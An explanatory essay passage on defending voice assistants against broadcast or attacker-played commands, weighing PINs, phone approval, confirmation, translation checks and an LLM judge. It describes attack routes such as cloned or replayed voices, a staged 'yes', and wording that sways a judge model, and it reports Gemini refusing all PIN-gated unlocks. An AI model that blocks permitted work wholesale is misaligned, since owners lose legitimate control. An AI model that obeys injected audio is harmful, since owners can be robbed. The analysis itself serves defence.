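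Hong and colleagues tested such a detector. Its equal error rate was 0.83 per cent on fakes from the three programs used to train it, but 24.84 per cent on speech from eight other systems. At the threshold that gives the higher rate, an assistant would also reject about a quarter of genuine requests. If a clone had a 56.2 per cent chance of passing the recogniser and an independent 24.84 per cent chance of passing the detector, about one attempt in seven would pass both. Background noise raised the detector's error rate from 0.83 to 16.24 per cent, although training on noisy recordings reduced it to 2.55 per cent.

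Another check, liveness detection, tries to determine whether the sound came from a person or a loudspeaker. This would be the right check for speech from a television, whoever's voice it is. *Your Microphone Array Retains Your Identity* (2025) uses the several microphones in a smart speaker to do this, and assumes an attacker who has recordings of the owner and remote control of a smart TV or phone. It calls replaying a genuine recording the most effective form of voice spoofing, because the recording preserves the most of the victim's voice. The makers' guides to voice recognition don't mention a liveness check.

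In May 2026, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, closed a separate service that call centres used to verify callers by voice, as its *Use real-time caller authentication with Voice ID in Connect Customer* had announced. But Biometric Update's *Amazon to end support for voice biometrics, recommends Pindrop* reported that Amazon was sending customers to another supplier of voice authentication, so the closure is poor evidence that the company had stopped trusting the method.

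### Codes and phone approval

The first five steps of the argument still hold when the assistant requires a PIN. An attacker may make the assistant misjudge what the owner wants, but will also need the PIN to open the door.

Under Google's *Secondary User Verification*, a company that wants its device certified for Google Assistant must require a PIN for unlocking, for disarming an alarm, for switching a camera on or off, and for opening or closing doors, garages, gates and windows. An attack on Gemini by Or Yair nonetheless opened a window after a misplaced "yes", perhaps because the window was connected as some other type of device or because Google added the rule later. Locking a door needs no PIN, which makes sense because doing it by mistake is usually just a nuisance, whereas a mistaken unlocking may let in a burglar.

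Amazon said in September 2026 that Alexa can't unlock a door until the owner enables the feature in the app. The lock maker Schlage says that the owner must then choose a four-digit PIN and say it each time they ask Alexa to unlock the door, and that Alexa disables unlocking after three wrong attempts. For cars, Amazon's *Security Testing for Connected Vehicles* requires either a PIN that the user sets up and the carmaker manages, or a code combined with voice recognition.

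Purchases get weaker protection. Amazon's *Require a Voice Code for Purchases with Alexa* describes a four-digit code that the owner can switch on, and its *Turn Alexa Voice Purchasing On or Off* explains how to disable buying by voice. Skill developers can also add their own PIN. Amazon's *Add PIN Confirmation to Alexa Skills*, updated in July 2026, says developers can make it mandatory or optional. If the PIN is optional, Amazon's sample code completes requests without it for users who haven't turned it on. A bank that copied the sample and made the PIN optional would leave those customers unprotected.

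An attacker with three guesses at a random four-digit PIN has a 0.03 per cent chance of success. But the owner has to say the PIN aloud, so a guest can overhear it or a hijacked television with a microphone can record it. The PIN gives no protection against anyone who has learned it this way. Schlage recommends changing it regularly, as one would a computer password.

Some genuine requests also fail. If the recogniser gets each digit right 98 per cent of the time (an invented figure), it gets all four right 92 per cent of the time, so about one owner in 13 has to repeat the PIN.

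The move to language models has made the inconvenience far greater for some owners. The lock maker Nuki tells customers that they can't currently lock or unlock their doors by voice through Google Home, and blames the switch to Gemini and a limitation in how it handles actions that need a PIN. In *Gemini can't control devices that require a PIN*, a thread on Google's forum, ElPell asked why Gemini on a watch wouldn't open a garage door. A specialist answered that Gemini blocks such actions and suggested going back to Google Assistant. Refusing every request to unlock a door prevents misuse, but it also rejects every genuine request.

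Apple's phone approval avoids the risk of someone overhearing a spoken PIN, and an attacker who can only make sounds can't unlock the owner's iPhone. For making a payment or unlocking a door, it protects better than any of the voice checks, but it is less convenient. In *Homepod mini and personal device*, a post on Apple's forum, an owner complains that a HomePod will lock the front door but requires the iPhone to unlock it. The complaint is fair, because someone with an iPhone in hand has little need of a voice assistant.

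### Confirming and clarifying

Confirmation addresses step 4. The assistant tells the user what it is about to do and waits for agreement, instead of relying on a shared context. This works only if the confirmation question specifies the action, including any details the assistant has filled in.

Google's examples for developers differ in how much the confirmation tells the user. In one, a user asks to dim the living-room light, and the assistant says it is dimming the light and asks "Are you sure?" The command sets the brightness to 12, but the user never hears that number. In another, a user asks for heating without mentioning a temperature, and the assistant asks whether to set it to 28 degrees, which gives the user a first chance to object to that temperature. Amazon's example for a taxi skill is better still, because Alexa gives the destination, price and journey time before asking whether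 to book, and then asks for a PIN.

Even when an assistant asks a complete question, it can pick up a "yes" meant for something else. It would be safer to have the user repeat part of the action, because someone answering "Are you there?" won't say "open the window" by accident. It would also be sensible to have ordinary software, rather than a language model, write the question from the command it is about to send, because a stranger's message may influence the model's wording. Neither change would stop an attacker who plays both the request and the reply, which is presumably why Google doesn't recommend yes-or-no confirmation for security devices.

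It also matters when the assistant asks for confirmation. Amazon says that Alexa+ checks the price and confirms with the customer before ordering washing-up liquid. But Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* (2026) describes an Auto-Buy feature that purchases a product once its price falls to a set target. The customer may have approved that purchase weeks earlier, so the assistant should be most careful when somebody sets up an Auto-Buy rule.

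A clarifying question, such as "Which bill?", addresses the move from step 2 to step 3, because an unsure assistant no longer has to assume relevance. Only someone interested in the exchange is likely to give the information it asks for. A character in a drama probably won't answer it, whereas "yes" turns up in almost any conversation. An attacker can answer it more easily, because a household has only a few bills and "electricity" is a good guess. The attacker can also practice at home on the same model of speaker to learn how long a pause to leave before the answer.

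An assistant's questions can also do harm. The Echo in Portland asked whom to send its message to and mistook background conversation for an answer. An assistant should therefore apply the same tests to the reply as to the original request, and drop the request if the reply fails them. Latif and colleagues' decision program asked a question in about a quarter of genuine requests, which would be tolerable for payments but very annoying when someone only wants to turn on a light.

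### Translating the request

Bispham's thesis proposes a check that needs no help from the user. The assistant translates an utterance into a second language, works out the intent of each version, and refuses to act if the two intents differ. A pun rarely still works in translation, so this should expose a missense attack. The check addresses step 2 by helping the assistant recognise irrelevant speech that its classifier has accepted.

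In German, for example, an account balance is "Guthaben", while a person's balance is "Gleichgewicht". The English sentences "Tell me the current balance" and "I kept my balance in the current" share the words "current" and "balance", but their German translations have no significant words in common.

Bispham had no assistant that worked in two languages, so she counted shared words instead. She used Google Translate to put nine of her successful attack sentences and the commands they had triggered into German. The number of words shared by sentence and command fell in seven of the nine pairs, but it fell to zero in only two. The total fell from 21 to 12. "Your card is an ace" kept its one shared word, because German uses "Karte" for both bank cards and playing cards.

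These results overstate how well the method works, because Bispham left out sentences that Google Translate had got wrong. One was "bill of an anchor", which it translated with "Rechnung", the German word for an invoice. The Alexa skill had made the same mistake, so both versions would have been about an invoice and the check would probably have let the sentence through. Mistranslations should count as failures of the defence.

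Mistranslation can also block a genuine request. Bispham acknowledged this and suggested letting users override the block by answering a question that a machine would find hard. Language models have since made such questions much harder to write. They have also made the check much less necessary, since a model that can tell the two senses of "balance" apart from context doesn't need to translate the word into German.

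### A second model as judge

A second model can check whether a request fits the situation. For "pay my bill", it might check whether the television is on, whether a bill is due and whether this owner has ever paid one by voice. Like the translation check, this safeguard targets step 2, but it uses evidence from outside the sentence.

Samsung's system, which Saraswat and colleagues tested in 2026, comes closest to a measured example, although it checked whether the user had meant to wake the device, not whether a payment made sense. In the home that Kim and colleagues assumed, only about half of the speech their system accepted with a television on was meant for the assistant. Samsung's check stopped 41 per cent of false wake-ups and refused 2 per cent of genuine requests in clean recordings. At those rates, it would raise the share of accepted speech meant for the assistant to 62 per cent.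 That is more than enough to play a song, but the payment in the earlier example needed 95 per cent. To reach that level without refusing any genuine requests, the second model would have to stop about 95 per cent of the false ones.

An attacker can also try to fool the second model, which acts as the judge. For example, a request to pay the electricity bill fits the situation on the day the bill is due. If the judge receives the transcript, the wording may influence it as it influences the first model, and two models trained in similar ways may make the same mistakes. The judge is safer if it relies mainly on facts that the speaker can't alter, such as the due date or a list of approved payees.

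### "Pay my bill" from the television

The three versions of the television's request fare differently:

| Safeguard | Character in a drama | Attacker's recording, stranger's voice | Attacker's recording, owner's cloned voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Translation check | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Speaker recognition | Almost always stopped | Almost always stopped | Often passes |
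| Liveness detection | Stopped if it works | Stopped if it works | Stopped if it works |
| Second model | Often stopped | Passes if a bill is due | Passes if a bill is due |
| "Pay the electricity bill, £84?" | Stopped unless a stray "yes" follows | Passes if the recording includes "yes" | Passes if the recording includes "yes" |
| "Which bill?" | Usually stopped | Passes if the attacker guesses a bill | Passes if the attacker guesses a bill |
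| Spoken PIN | Stopped | Stopped unless the attacker knows it | Stopped unless the attacker knows it |
| Approval on the owner's phone | Stopped unless the owner taps by mistake | Stopped unless the owner taps by mistake | Stopped unless the owner taps by mistake |

The translation check doesn't help here because "pay my bill" isn't a pun, and its German translation is also a request to pay a bill. Altering the sound of a broadcast, as Apple did for its presentation, would help only in the case of the drama.

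Speaker recognition and a second model take little effort from the owner, and together they should handle most accidents. Protecting against attacks requires a PIN or a phone. In Amazon's taxi example, the customer has to speak three times instead of once, which seems reasonable for a payment. The owner can still say "stop" on hearing the television, but only if they are in the room.

A bank can also limit the harm a mistake does. If the assistant can pay only companies already on the owner's list, up to a fixed amount, an attacker gets no money, and the worst likely result is that an electricity bill is paid early. Apple's *Set up voice recognition and Personal Requests* says that the owner's phone gets a notification when a HomePod fulfils a personal request. A similar notice, with a day to cancel, would let the owner undo a payment. If the chance to cancel cut the harm of an unwanted payment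 in the earlier example from 95 units to 10, the confidence the assistant needs before paying would fall from 95 per cent to 67.
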